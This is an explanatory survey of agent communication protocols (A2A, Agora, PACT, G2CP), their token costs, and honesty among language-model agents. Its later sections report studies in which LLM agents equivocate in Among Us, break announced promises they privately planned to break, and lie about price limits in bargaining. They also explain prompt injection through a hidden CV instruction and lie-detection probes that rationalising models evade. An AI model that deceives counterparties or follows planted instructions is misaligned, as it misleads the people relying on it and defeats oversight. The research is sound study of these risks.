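People do business without a formal ontology by relying on context and asking when something is unclear. Agents that can do the same have less need for a standard that defines every term in advance. Finding partners also takes less work. Someone had to give a KQML facilitator the background knowledge to match questions to advertisements, whereas a language model already has much of that knowledge and can read a skill's description in an agent card. Plain text also allows answers that fixed message types exclude, such as "I'll see what I can do", which the Coordinator's menus did not offer.

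Agents can still be exact when a term matters, because an A2A message can include structured data alongside its text. For example, a customer's agent could add the airport code SPI to specify Springfield, Illinois.

Yuan and colleagues argue that developers still do the work of agreeing on meaning, but now do it in prompts, wrappers and the code that coordinates agents. For example, a developer at a retailer that buys from several warehouses might add to the agent's prompt that "shipped" means collected by the carrier, that all dates are in the retailer's time zone, and that the agent should ask if two orders match. These instructions are a small ontology that no other company can see or reuse, and each warehouse's developer may have written a different one.

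Misunderstandings can also be harder to notice, because a language model can nearly always find a plausible reading of a message and act on it. A FIPA agent that met an unknown term could send *not-understood*, and often had no other option. If the warehouse's agent takes "shipped" to mean that the order has left the shelf, both agents may complete the exchange without reporting an error, and the retailer may not learn of the misunderstanding until a customer complains.

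Some companies are rebuilding shared definitions for this reason. In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), a Chinese trade article on the limits of MCP and A2A, Felix Van de Maele, the head of the software company Collibra, says that businesses that have not agreed on their own terms cannot entrust answers to agents. The article recommends a "context layer" that defines business terms and records how customers, orders and other entities relate. FIPA's engineers would have called much of this an ontology. Collibra has an interest in the argument because it sells tools for managing such definitions, but electronics companies had the same problem and solved it through RosettaNet.

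Whether natural language is enough depends largely on how serious a mistake would be and how soon somebody would notice it. A sentence is enough for a one-off question whose answer a person will read, but two companies exchanging thousands of orders a day still have to agree on what "shipped" means. A2A lets them send the agreed data but lacks the ontology field that KQML and FIPA ACL had, so they need an extension or their own convention to specify which definitions apply.

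According to Ghumare, A2A also does not define the meanings of skills or provide a standard registry. Choosing an agent for a task therefore requires either a call to a model or the developer's own table.

### Who uses A2A?

A2A's backers mostly describe its adoption by counting supporters. The Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol, up from about 50 a year earlier. In the same month, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reported over 100 technology companies, perhaps because it left out other kinds of organisation. In late August, the project's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) still reported over 150. It also described use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but gave no numbers of agents, tasks or messages.

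Software companies have made A2A easy to obtain. Google, Amazon and Microsoft support it in their cloud services, and Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced support for version 1.0 in its toolkit for building agents. In 1999, by contrast, Labrou and colleagues found no major company interested in the ACLs. This support does not prove that companies will use A2A to deal with strangers, since IBM, Microsoft and SAP also backed the UDDI directories that they closed in 2006.

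One detailed account of production use comes from Eon, a cloud data company, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Eon had built an assistant from several specialised agents. When three of them had to run as separate programs, its engineers connected them through A2A instead of designing an interface for each. They found that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's source for a second person to check it, but they would still choose it again. However, Eon owns the agents on both sides, as most of JADE's industrial users did.

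A public agent card is better evidence of interest in outside partners. In September 2026, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue by the directory APIs.io, listed 421 providers that published one, with 2,667 skills in total. Many of the larger entries sell small services to agents for a fee per call, such as company data or document conversion. The catalogue rates only 258 of the cards as correct, but this figure is unreliable because its test marks the field *supportedInterfaces* as an error, although version 1.0 requires it. A card shows only that a company is willing to receive tasks, and some of these agents may never have received one.

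The least favourable figure comes from a picture caption in Rijo's article of November 2026, which says that "only 5 of 22 AI firms use it". The caption does not name the firms or define use, so the figure is too vague to compare with the others. The article also reports that the reference agents of IAB Tech Lab, the online advertising industry's standards body, rely mainly on MCP, even when they buy and sell advertising, and use A2A for conversational queries. An advertising company that has already decided what a deal contains can offer it as a tool with fixed inputs, and needs a conversation only for whatever it has not decided in advance.

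## Messages when every token is paid for, 2024–2026

An advertising company can answer each call with ordinary code if it offers a deal as a fixed tool, but an agent that discusses the deal in conversation has to run a language model on every message. The agent's owner pays for the tokens the model reads and writes, so a few dozen extra characters in a message, which KQML's designers could ignore, now add to the owner's bill.

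*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the text that agents exchange "communication tokens", to distinguish it from users' prompts and models' private reasoning. It reports that OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, handled 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026. The figures cover every kind of use, so they don't show how much of the growth came from agents talking to each other.

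### What a conversation costs

A language model does not remember earlier calls, so an agent that wants to reply has to send the model the conversation so far. Suppose agents take turns adding to a shared transcript until it holds K messages of m tokens each. Together they write mK tokens. The author of the second message reads one earlier message, the author of the third reads two, and so on, so together they read

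m(1 + 2 + … + (K − 1)) = mK(K − 1)/2

The table shows some results at illustrative prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

| Conversation | Tokens written | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 messages of 300 tokens | 6,000 | 57,000 | $0.26 |
| 20 messages of 100 tokens | 2,000 | 19,000 | $0.09 |
| 10 messages of 300 tokens | 3,000 | 13,500 | $0.09 |
| 40 messages of 300 tokens | 12,000 | 234,000 | $0.88 |

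Halving the number of messages saves about as much here as cutting each message's length by two thirds, because the amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. At these prices, reading costs more than writing once a conversation passes 11 messages.

Prices differ widely between models. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) gives September 2026 list prices for Qwen3.5-27B of $0.195 per million tokens read and $1.56 per million written. At those prices, the first conversation in the table costs two cents.

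The formula covers only the messages. Many models also write out private reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output. If the sender reasons for 1,000 tokens before each of the 20 messages, the total rises from $0.26 to $0.56. If the system also adds the reasoning to the transcript, every later agent reads it too, and the total rises to $1.13.

Caching makes rereading cheaper. A provider can store its work on the start of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. According to *Agentic-imodels* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI charge roughly a tenth of the normal input price for these reused tokens. If a retailer's agent and a warehouse's agent take turns and each has its own cache, the 20-message conversation costs about $0.14, and writing accounts for two thirds of that. Twenty messages of 100 tokens are then cheaper than ten of 300.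 But if 20 different agents write one message each, and each agent's prompt starts with its own instructions, nothing can be reused and the cost stays at $0.26.

A system can also pass on less of the history. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes passing on either a summary, which may drop important details, or only the most relevant earlier messages, found by search. Summaries can save little because writing them also costs money. Suppose a separate model rewrites a 300-token summary after every message, and each agent reads only the summary. The 20-message conversation then costs $0.23, which is slightly less than with an uncached full history but more than with a cached one. At 40 messages, summaries cost about half as much as an uncached history but still more than a cached one.

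### One request in three forms

The scheduler's request to deliver box017 takes up several lines in FIPA ACL. In compact JSON it could be:

```
{"from":"scheduler","to":"robot","act":"request","id":"order567",
 "do":"deliver","box":"017","loc":[12,19]}
```

As a sentence, it is "Please deliver box 017 to location (12, 19)." The token counts below are estimates, and models split text differently.

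| Form | Whole message | Content alone |
|---|---|---|
| FIPA ACL, 2002 standard | 80 | 25 |
| FIPA ACL, 2000 draft | 45 | 15 |
| Compact JSON | 35 | 15 |
| Sentence | 15 | 15 |

FIPA's 2000 draft identifies agents by plain names, while the 2002 standard wraps each name in an *agent-identifier* expression, which accounts for much of the difference in length between the two. The content takes about the same number of tokens in the draft, in JSON and in English. The English sentence is shortest because it leaves out the sender, the receiver and the label for the reply, which other software then has to carry.

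At the illustrative prices, if one model writes the message and another reads it, a thousand requests cost about $1.44 in the 2002 format and $0.27 as sentences. But the robot's model also has to work out what to do with each sentence. If it needs 1,500 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions each time and writes a 50-token command, this adds $5.25 per thousand requests, or $1.20 if the instructions are cached, which is much more than the sentences themselves cost.

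A program that reads a fixed format can skip this step. When ordinary code both writes and reads the FIPA message, as in most JADE systems, the tokens cost nothing because no model processes them, so the longest of the four messages can be the cheapest to use. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) makes the related point that explicit performatives let the older agents process small messages quickly.

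JSON does not guarantee this saving. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that a message can have a standard structure and still contain a phrase such as "New York", which the receiver's model has to interpret. An A2A message with a sentence in its text field has the same problem. To act without a model, the robot's code needs values whose meaning the developers have already settled, such as a box number and two coordinates.

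Delivering a message also adds delay, which is separate from the token bill. *The Cost of a Hop* (2026) benchmarks NLIP and A2A by breaking down the delay each protocol adds, without examining the content of the agents' messages. Shrinking a message in transit, as FIPA's one-byte codes did, doesn't reduce the token bill if software unpacks it into the same text before passing it to the model.

### Language models writing KQML

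No published experiment seems to have had language models exchange complete FIPA ACL messages. The closest experiment used a simplified form of KQML. In *Beyond Natural Language*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave two agents different parts of the information needed to answer a question, such as two halves of a book, and had them talk until they could answer it. In one version, the agents had to write every message as a performative, a content field and a receiver. In another, a prompt encouraged them to choose their own efficient format.

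The table gives the average number of tokens per conversation between two copies of GPT-4, with a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer matched the correct one.

| Questions from | Plain language | KQML style | Format the models chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotpot QA | 145 (0.69) | 314 (0.76) | 115 (0.76) |
| Wiki Hop | 238 (0.50) | 368 (0.53) | 146 (0.52) |
| Narrative QA | 241 (0.43) | 343 (0.28) | 142 (0.43) |

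KQML-style messages used between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many tokens as plain language. Agents using them gave slightly better answers on two sets of questions and much worse answers on the third. A JSON version of the same format did no better overall. Chen and colleagues do not separate the effect of longer messages from that of more messages, so the extra tokens may not all come from the format's brackets and keywords.

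The formats the models chose often resembled an ACL. An "@" marked the receiver, a short phrase such as "ContextCheck" served as the performative, and a few words of content followed. The agents also dropped pleasantries. A label for the speech act therefore seems compatible with short messages, at least for the 2023 models in this experiment. But a model read every message in these tests, so the formats could not save money by letting code read them.

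### Agora: negotiating a format when it pays

A fixed format is worth having when two agents exchange the same kind of message often enough. In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) proposed that agents decide for themselves when one is worth having. Michael Wooldridge, who had formulated the verification problem for ACLs in the 1990s, was a co-author.

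"A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models" (2024) describes a "trilemma" between versatility, efficiency and portability. A versatile protocol can carry many kinds of messages, an efficient one uses little computing and network capacity, and a portable one takes little work to support. Britain's open banking standard, for example, is easy for developers to implement but covers only banking data. Formal ontologies can express almost anything, but someone has to program each agent to use them. Natural language is versatile and needs little programming, but running a model for every message is expensive.

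Their system, Agora, lets agents switch between these options. Two agents start in natural language. When they often repeat a kind of request, their models negotiate a format for it and record it in a protocol document, a plain-text description of what each message contains. Each model can then write a routine, a short program that handles these messages without calling the model. Later messages include a hash, a code computed from the document's text that identifies the exact version. If the receiver has no routine, its model can read the document and reply. If a routine fails, the agents return to natural language.

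In the first demonstration, a London tour company's agent asks a weather service's agent for forecasts. After a short negotiation, they agree that requests will contain a date and a location, and replies will give the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and one of four weather conditions. Negotiating this format and writing the routines cost $0.043, compared with an average of $0.020 for an exchange in natural language. The agreement therefore pays for itself by the third exchange, when natural language would have cost $0.060.

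This is a very low price for work that took committees months, but the agreement also specifies little. It defines the location only as a string of text, so a request about Springfield would be as ambiguous in the new format as in English. Once a routine handles the request, no model is involved that could clarify which Springfield the sender means.

The larger demonstration had 85 assistant agents send 1,000 requests to 15 agents that offered services such as taxis, restaurants and hotels. The model calls cost $36.23 with natural language alone and $7.67 with Agora. Natural-language messages still accounted for 54 per cent of the Agora cost. Looking for suitable existing protocols took 22 per cent, writing routines 17 per cent and negotiation only 6 per cent.

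The setting made reuse easy. Agents could complete every task in one round of communication, and many of their tools were simulated. Some assistants sent far more requests than others, which gave them more chances to reuse a format. Marro and colleagues also set by hand how many exchanges an agent should complete before looking for a protocol or negotiating one. They compare the two networks' costs but not how often each gave correct answers, and they use the prices of 2024 models. The fivefold saving therefore applies to this mix of requests. The break-even calculation is more general, because a format is mostly a one-time cost, while the cost of interpretation recurs with every message.

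### PACT: what to put in the transcript

For requests that no routine can handle, agents can still send each other less text. In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested what one agent needs to pass on to the next. In one setting, two agents each held part of the evidence for an answer. In the other, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked on a problem in turn.

Passing on everything an agent wrote, including its reasoning, used many tokens and rarely gave the best answers, but the obvious ways to shorten messages were also unreliable. Sending only the conclusion worked fairly well in the four-agent sequence, where each agent's role was clear, but much worse when the agents had to combine evidence. When the two agents sent only their work product, they ran for more turns and used about three times as many tokens, apparently because they no longer gave each other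 cues to stop. Leaving too much out of each message can therefore increase K in the cost formula.

Huang, Wu and Zhang therefore designed a format called PACT (no relation to the 1990s testbed). An agent can reason as long as it likes, but only a short record with three fields enters the shared transcript:

- Action: what the agent has done, or what the next agent should do.
- State: the evidence or observation behind it.
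- Result: the output that the next agent needs.

PACT used 38.7 per cent fewer tokens on average than three other ways of organising the agents, with similar or better results. This average depends heavily on which alternatives are included. One, a three-round debate among four agents, used four to five times as many tokens as PACT in the planning-and-solving tests. On the split-evidence questions, PACT used between 8 and 24 per cent fewer tokens than the alternative that used the fewest.

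The Action field functions partly as a performative, since it indicates how the receiver should use the rest of the message. Removing it lowered the score on one set of questions from 69.9 to 64.9 out of 100 and slightly increased the number of tokens, so in this test the field saved more tokens than it used. When only the result was kept, the score fell to 64.3 and token use rose by 12.9 per cent.

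Huang and colleagues also added the format to two coding agents and gave each 500 real software problems. OpenHands solved 115, up from 97, and used about 10 per cent fewer tokens per solved problem. SWE-agent solved 121, down from 128, but read half as many tokens. SWE-agent is a single agent rereading its own history, so that result concerns note-taking more than communication. All the tests used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Where most of the history is cached, halving the tokens read would save less than half the cost of reading.

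### G2CP: messages about a shared graph

Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026), in *G2CP*, went further and removed natural language from the messages altogether. Their agents help maintain industrial machinery and share a knowledge graph, a database of items such as parts and faults with labelled links between them. They use seven performatives, including *request*, *inform* and *propose*, as FIPA's agents did. The content is an operation on the graph. An agent that needs the repair procedure for a worn bearing sends:

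```
REQUEST TRAVERSE FROM {Fault:bearing_wear_B4521}
VIA {addressed_by} DEPTH 1 RETURN SUBGRAPH
```

With this message, the sender asks the receiver to start at the fault, follow the *addressed_by* links for one step, and return what it finds. Ben Khaled and Monticolo count 41 tokens for this exchange and 287 for its natural-language equivalent. Both agents use the same graph, so they cannot mean different bearings by the same identifier.

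On 500 invented maintenance questions, the agents averaged 768 tokens with G2CP and answered 90 per cent correctly. They averaged 2,134 tokens with JSON and answered 74 per cent correctly, and 2,847 tokens with free text and answered 67 per cent correctly. In 21 real cases from two companies, the agents diagnosed the fault correctly 18 times with G2CP and 11 times with free text.

The reported figures count only messages between agents. They leave out the model calls that G2CP's dispatcher makes before it can send an operation, which pick out the items in the user's question, classify the question and choose how many links to follow. Yet they include 1,456 tokens for a single agent that had no other agent to message, so the counting may not be consistent. The free-text agents also used some of their tokens on phrases such as "Thank you for the diagnosis", and an instruction to be brief might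 have reduced the difference.

The shared graph also brings back the labour of writing an ontology. Ben Khaled and Monticolo estimate that building one takes 200 to 500 hours. If an hour costs $50 and the saved tokens would have cost $15 per million, G2CP saves about three cents a question compared with free text, and it would take roughly 320,000 questions to recover the cost of 200 hours of work. A maintenance company would have a better reason to build the graph if it prevented expensive misdiagnoses.

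One owner controls the whole system, which also makes other problems easier. Under G2CP's rules, a *request* by itself commits the receiver to carry out the operation or report an error. An agent from another company could refuse the request, like Austin's castaway.

### Exchanging internal states

Researchers have also tried having agents communicate without human-readable messages. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into text one token at a time. If two agents run on suitable models, one can send these numbers directly to the other.

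*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen works on this idea, published up to July 2026. Most methods send an embedding, a hidden state or a key-value cache. An embedding represents a token as it enters the model. A hidden state is the output of a later layer and also reflects the surrounding text. A key-value cache stores what a model has computed about every token so far, so the receiver can continue as if it had read the whole text itself.

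The reported savings are large. One method, Interlat, cut delays by a factor of up to 24 on long tasks. Another, Agent Primitives, used a quarter to a third as many tokens as comparable agents that exchanged text. Liu warns against ranking the methods by such figures, because the studies used different models, hardware and definitions of delay.

Sending a state saves time only if

time saved > setup time + S/B + time to align the models + time to insert the state

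where S is the size of the state and B is the speed of the connection. Take a model whose cache needs 128 kilobytes per token. The cache for a 4,000-token text is then about 500 megabytes, while the text itself is about 16 kilobytes. Between two processors in one machine the transfer can take a few thousandths of a second. Over a connection of one gigabit per second it takes about four seconds, and it would probably be quicker to send the text and have the receiver read it.

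Compatibility is a stricter limit, because twelve of the methods assume that both agents run the same model, and most of the others need extra training to translate between models. Whoever sets up the exchange also needs access to both agents' model internals, which companies that sell models by the token do not normally give their customers. The methods therefore suit a single organisation that runs its own models and pays for hardware rather than tokens.

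People also lose the ability to read what the agents tell each other. Liu cites an experiment in which checks on the visible text missed tampering with the transmitted state. He suggests that agents from different organisations send a short readable statement with the state, and that software bind the two so that nobody can change one without the other. The statement and the state could still differ in meaning. If a warehouse's agent sent an offer only as a key-value cache, neither company could later show a court or a marketplace what the warehouse had offered. Commitment semantics therefore cannot work on such a channel without the readable statement.

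*CBCL* (2026), which proposes a new formal agent language, also observes that turning a model's state into words loses information, but concludes that agents should write formal messages. Agents using CBCL can propose and adopt new dialects through the protocol itself, which KQML left to agreements between developers. A formal message makes the sender's request more explicit, but it does not recover everything the words left out. For example, the receiver learns that the sender was 70 per cent sure of a date only if the format has a field for confidence and the sender fills it in.

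### What token prices change in the old languages

Nested content is the least suited to per-token pricing. In FIPA's example of *cancel*, an agent that no longer wants reports on the price of a widget has to quote its entire earlier request. That request contains another complete message, with backslashes before the inner quotation marks. The example identifies the two agents eight times in total and would take roughly 150 tokens. A2A's *CancelTask* needs only the task's identifier.

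The lack of a budget also matters more when every token costs money. If a reply lists all ten thousand orders in the warehouse's records, at 20 tokens each, the retailer pays $0.60 to read it. A field that sets the maximum length of a reply would prevent this. KQML's abandoned "work level" for questions would also be useful again.

Token prices make one part of Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's rule easier to apply, since an agent can now calculate the cost of a message before sending it, though it still has to estimate the message's value. In the uncached 20-message conversation, the first 300-token message costs about 2.2 cents, because it is processed again for each of the 19 later messages, while the last costs less than half a cent.

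When every token costs money, it becomes more valuable for code to be able to handle a message without a model. A scheduler that receives *agree* from the robot can update its records with ordinary code and run a model only for a *refuse* with an unexpected reason. Reid Smith's Contract Net becomes attractive for the same reason. If a buyer announces a task to 100 agents and each runs a model to read it and write a bid, the money spent on 99 of those bids is wasted. If the announcement states who is eligible in a form that code can check, most of the agents never need to start their models.

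The formal definitions cost nothing to send because they were never part of the message. But a model needs some explanation of the labels, and its owner pays to include one in the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists eight performatives inspired by FIPA, each with a one-line definition. Its *confirm* reports that something has happened, whereas FIPA reserved *confirm* for a receiver that already thinks the statement likely. Two developers who write their own one-line definitions could easily end up with incompatible dialects, as KQML's users did.

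## Honesty among language-model agents, 2023–2026

FIPA assumed that every agent sending an *inform* message believed its content. A short definition in the prompt can explain *inform* to a language model, but it cannot make the model believe what it sends. It is also unclear what this assumption means for a language model, because a model can write "order 417 left on Thursday" without any settled view about the order.

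If that sentence is false, the warehouse's agent may have sent it for one of three reasons:

- The model made it up. It had no access to the shipping records and wrote a plausible day. Asked again, it might have written "Wednesday".
- The model lied. The records in its prompt show the order still on the shelf, and it wrote "Thursday" to keep the customer.
- Somebody else planted it. The agent read a forged delivery notice and passed it on in good faith.

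In FIPA's notation, where φ is the statement about Thursday, an agent that makes up the statement has neither B_i φ nor B_i ¬φ, and a liar has B_i ¬φ. An agent misled by a forgery has B_i φ, so it meets the sincerity condition. The retailer gets the wrong date in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better access to the records helps with invention, penalties help with lies, and checking where information came from helps with forgeries.

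### Searle's classes in a game of murder

In the game *Among Us*, crewmates carry out tasks while a few hidden impostors kill them. When somebody finds a body, the survivors discuss who did it and vote on whom to eject. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-based games in groups of four to eight. They sorted the 34,882 usable remarks from the discussions into Searle's classes, using his older name "representatives" for assertives.

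| Class | Crewmates | Impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Directives | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Representatives | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Commissives and expressives together | about 0.2% | about 0.2% |
| Declarations | None | None |

The paper gives 98 per cent directives overall, but since crewmates outnumber impostors, its own figures imply something closer to 99.

This result is strange for a game about who was where, because one would expect many representatives like the paper's example, "I saw Red in Storage right before the report." It may be partly because each remark got only one label, so a sighting followed by a call to vote had to count as one or the other.

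The labels also look unreliable. Google's Gemini model assigned them, and on a sample of 50 it agreed with human coders 72 per cent of the time, as often as the humans agreed with each other. But when it labelled the full set three times, all three labels matched for only 40.9 per cent of the remarks. If every run had labelled 98 per cent of the remarks as directives, all three labels would have matched for at least 94 per cent, so at least one run must have produced a very different distribution.

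Gemini also sorted the deceptive remarks by type, classing 91.2 per cent as equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened". Another 2.2 per cent were falsehoods and 0.7 per cent concealment, and the rest were missing or unclassifiable. These labels were more consistent, with 87.2 per cent the same in all three runs. None of the types had a reliable effect on who won. Agents equivocated more in games with more ejections. Milkowski and Weninger read this as a response to suspicion, but those games may simply have had more meetings, and so more chances to equivocate.

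A technically true equivocation passes FIPA's sincerity test, although it breaks Grice's maxims of quantity and manner. It does not prove an intention to mislead, because Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training models to sound safe and plausible can produce the same vagueness. They tested only one model, from 2024, so their finding of almost no outright lies may not hold for other models.

### Broken promises

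Promises allow a more exact test, because a tester can compare what an agent announces with what it does. In the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, and an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. Each agent comes out $3 ahead if everybody orders the cheap dish, but only $2 ahead if everybody orders the expensive one. If only one agent orders the expensive dish, it comes out $6.80 ahead and the others come out $1.80 ahead.

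In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this game and five others. They told each model in the prompt what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, and the model then chose in private. The models broke their word in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average, from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The models took 72.9 per cent of the chances to gain without harming the group and 38.4 per cent of the chances to gain at its expense.

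A judge model then read the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the models, most explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that this looks more like pursuing the payoff without reflection than deliberate deception. However, the experimenters had written the announcements, and the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. The experiment therefore tests how models treat a commitment already on record, not whether they make commitments sincerely.

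Testing sincerity also requires knowing what the agent intended when it spoke. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write a private plan, write a public announcement, and then choose an action. This design comes close to a direct test of Searle's sincerity condition for promises. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6, played the same six games over ten rounds.

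No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7 per cent of the time in the diner's dilemma but 15.3 per cent of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Where models broke their word most often, they had already written the deviation into their private plans in more than 90 per cent of cases.

That is good evidence of planned deception, with some reservations. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may suggest that the two can differ. Later prompts repeated the plan to the agent, and all of them told it to maximise its outcome. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect what determined the model's choice.

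Agents can also become honest without becoming cooperative. When Claude and GPT agents played the diner's dilemma together, nearly 90 per cent at first announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were still ordering the expensive dish, but announcing it truthfully. Their trust in each other rose, but their payoff stayed at $2.

A single Llama agent among four others earned much less than they did, averaging $0.82 a round against $2.37 for GPT agents, and $0.02 against $2.62 for Claude agents. Its behaviour is consistent with treating announcements as commitments, while the other models treated them as non-binding. The prompts did not define what an announcement committed anyone to. An ACL that defined *promise* as a commitment would have settled the meaning, but without a penalty for breaking promises, the other agents would have had just as much reason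 to break them.

### Lying about a price

In bargaining, an agent's prompt states its price limit, so a judge that has read the prompt can check the agent's claims about that limit without a theory of what models believe. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models this way, with each playing both buyer and seller of cheap goods such as rice and soap. Both sides sent a price and a message in each of up to six rounds.

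GPT-5.2 rated agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest), with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. When only one side knew both price limits, that side's average score was between 1.0 and 1.3. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a "fair price". A second judge, GLM 5.2, found outright lies more often but ranked the experiments in almost the same order.

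The misleading messages brought no advantage. The side that did not know the other's limit consistently got more than half of the gains, and about 70 per cent as a buyer when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles. That side opened with an offer beyond the other's true limit in about two thirds of trials, and the better-informed side conceded.

Training for profit produced tougher and less honest agents. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that depended only on its gains. When it acted as a seller, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, its average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. A company that trains its purchasing agent only on savings may therefore make it less honest without intending to.

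Models also differ in how often they lie in more realistic negotiations. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 25,000 transcripts of models negotiating in scenarios from business-school courses. It reports lie rates of 39.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.9 per cent for GPT-5.2, while xAI's models had rates in the single digits or low double digits. These rates also come from a judge model's assessments, so the differences between models are more informative than the exact figures.

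### When *inform* can work like *request*

An agent can also do harm without lying, if it acts on text that somebody has planted. In a conventional program, the performative determines which code runs, so nothing in the content of an *inform* can make the program treat the message as a *request*. A language model receives the label and the content in the same stream of tokens, and both affect what it writes next.

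In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers solved by passing data in a form that the database can never execute as a command. A model has no such separation between data and commands, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. An instruction hidden in a job applicant's CV can therefore influence a model that is supposed only to assess the CV.

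Labeling text as data reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify a text's source largely by how the text sounds, even when its label names a different source.

David C therefore recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do. He cites the rule that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. After reading a warehouse's message, the retailer's agent might be able to change a delivery date but not approve a payment. Performatives could be useful again here if code enforces them. A message marked *inform* could give the model access only to the tools for recording facts, whatever instructions its text contained, though the agent might still record a false date.

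### What the protocols check

Current protocols are better at establishing who sent a message than whether to believe it. An A2A server can require a client to log in, and should show a task only to clients with permission to see it. An agent card can also carry a digital signature. Ghumare explains that a valid signature lets the retailer detect whether anyone has altered the card since it was signed. The retailer still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key.

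Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, assessed MCP, A2A, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol for twelve kinds of weakness. They based their ratings on the protocols' designs, not on recorded attacks. They describe A2A's cards as unsigned, which overlooks the signatures that Ghumare describes. More importantly, they object that A2A authenticates the connection but does not require claims in a card or task to carry proof of who made them. A2A also does not check what messages mean. They rate A2A's risk during operation as moderate, and MCP's and Agora's overall risk as high.

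The cloud data company Eon found that A2A did not cover the asker's identity or the source of an answer, and had to work around both gaps. Teams and regions can define "active customer" differently, so the right answer depends on who is asking. Eon's engineers, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, describe putting the user's identity in *context_id*, the field that groups related tasks, but an outside agent would not know how to read it there.

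Provenance, the record of where an answer came from, was the bigger gap. A colleague who reads "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" cannot tell which data produced the number, and Eon had to write its own extension to A2A to carry that information. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes another optional extension, which logs the tools and agents that contributed to an answer. The log helps trace a mistake or a forged notice, but if the answering agent writes it, a dishonest agent can leave out a step.

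*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent infrastructure, points out that a task in the A2A protocol also carries no declared intent. AGNTCY's access controls can enforce a standing permission, such as permission to place orders with a warehouse. Support for permission tied to one task, such as replacing the goods missing from order 417, is still unfinished.

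These checks make it easier to hold the right company responsible, as commitment semantics requires, but they would not catch a false shipping date from a properly identified warehouse. A login identifies the sender only to the receiver, and only at the time. To prove to a marketplace later what the warehouse had written, the retailer would want the message itself signed, not just the agent card.

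### Can a tester read a model's beliefs?

The experiments so far use text and actions as evidence of honesty. If testers could read a model's beliefs from its internal states, they could address part of Wooldridge's verification problem by measurement.

The tester would first need to define a model's belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as an answer the model gives consistently in five attempts when prompted as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. A model that contradicts that answer while playing another role counts as lying. The test separates lies from made-up answers, which would tend to vary between attempts. It suits general knowledge better than shipping records, which the model sees only in its prompt. To adapt the test, the tester could show the same records to a copy of the model that has no stake in the sale.

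The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers in their tests, at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes another design, in which researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and apply the probe to its internal state as it answers yes or no. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that probes trained on true and false statements also work well on other datasets.

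The same paper cautions that these probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports detectors that fail under role-play and detectors that rely on spurious correlations. The role-play failures matter for commercial agents because a prompt that tells a model to act as a warehouse's negotiator also gives it a role.

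*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) found that probes detected a deceptive model at a high rate but missed a second model, the "fanatic", which generated justifications for its conduct. Those justifications lacked the internal conflict that the probes had learned to recognise. The main findings also held on a model from another family. If training led a sales agent to rationalise its misleading claims in this way, a probe might classify the agent as sincere.

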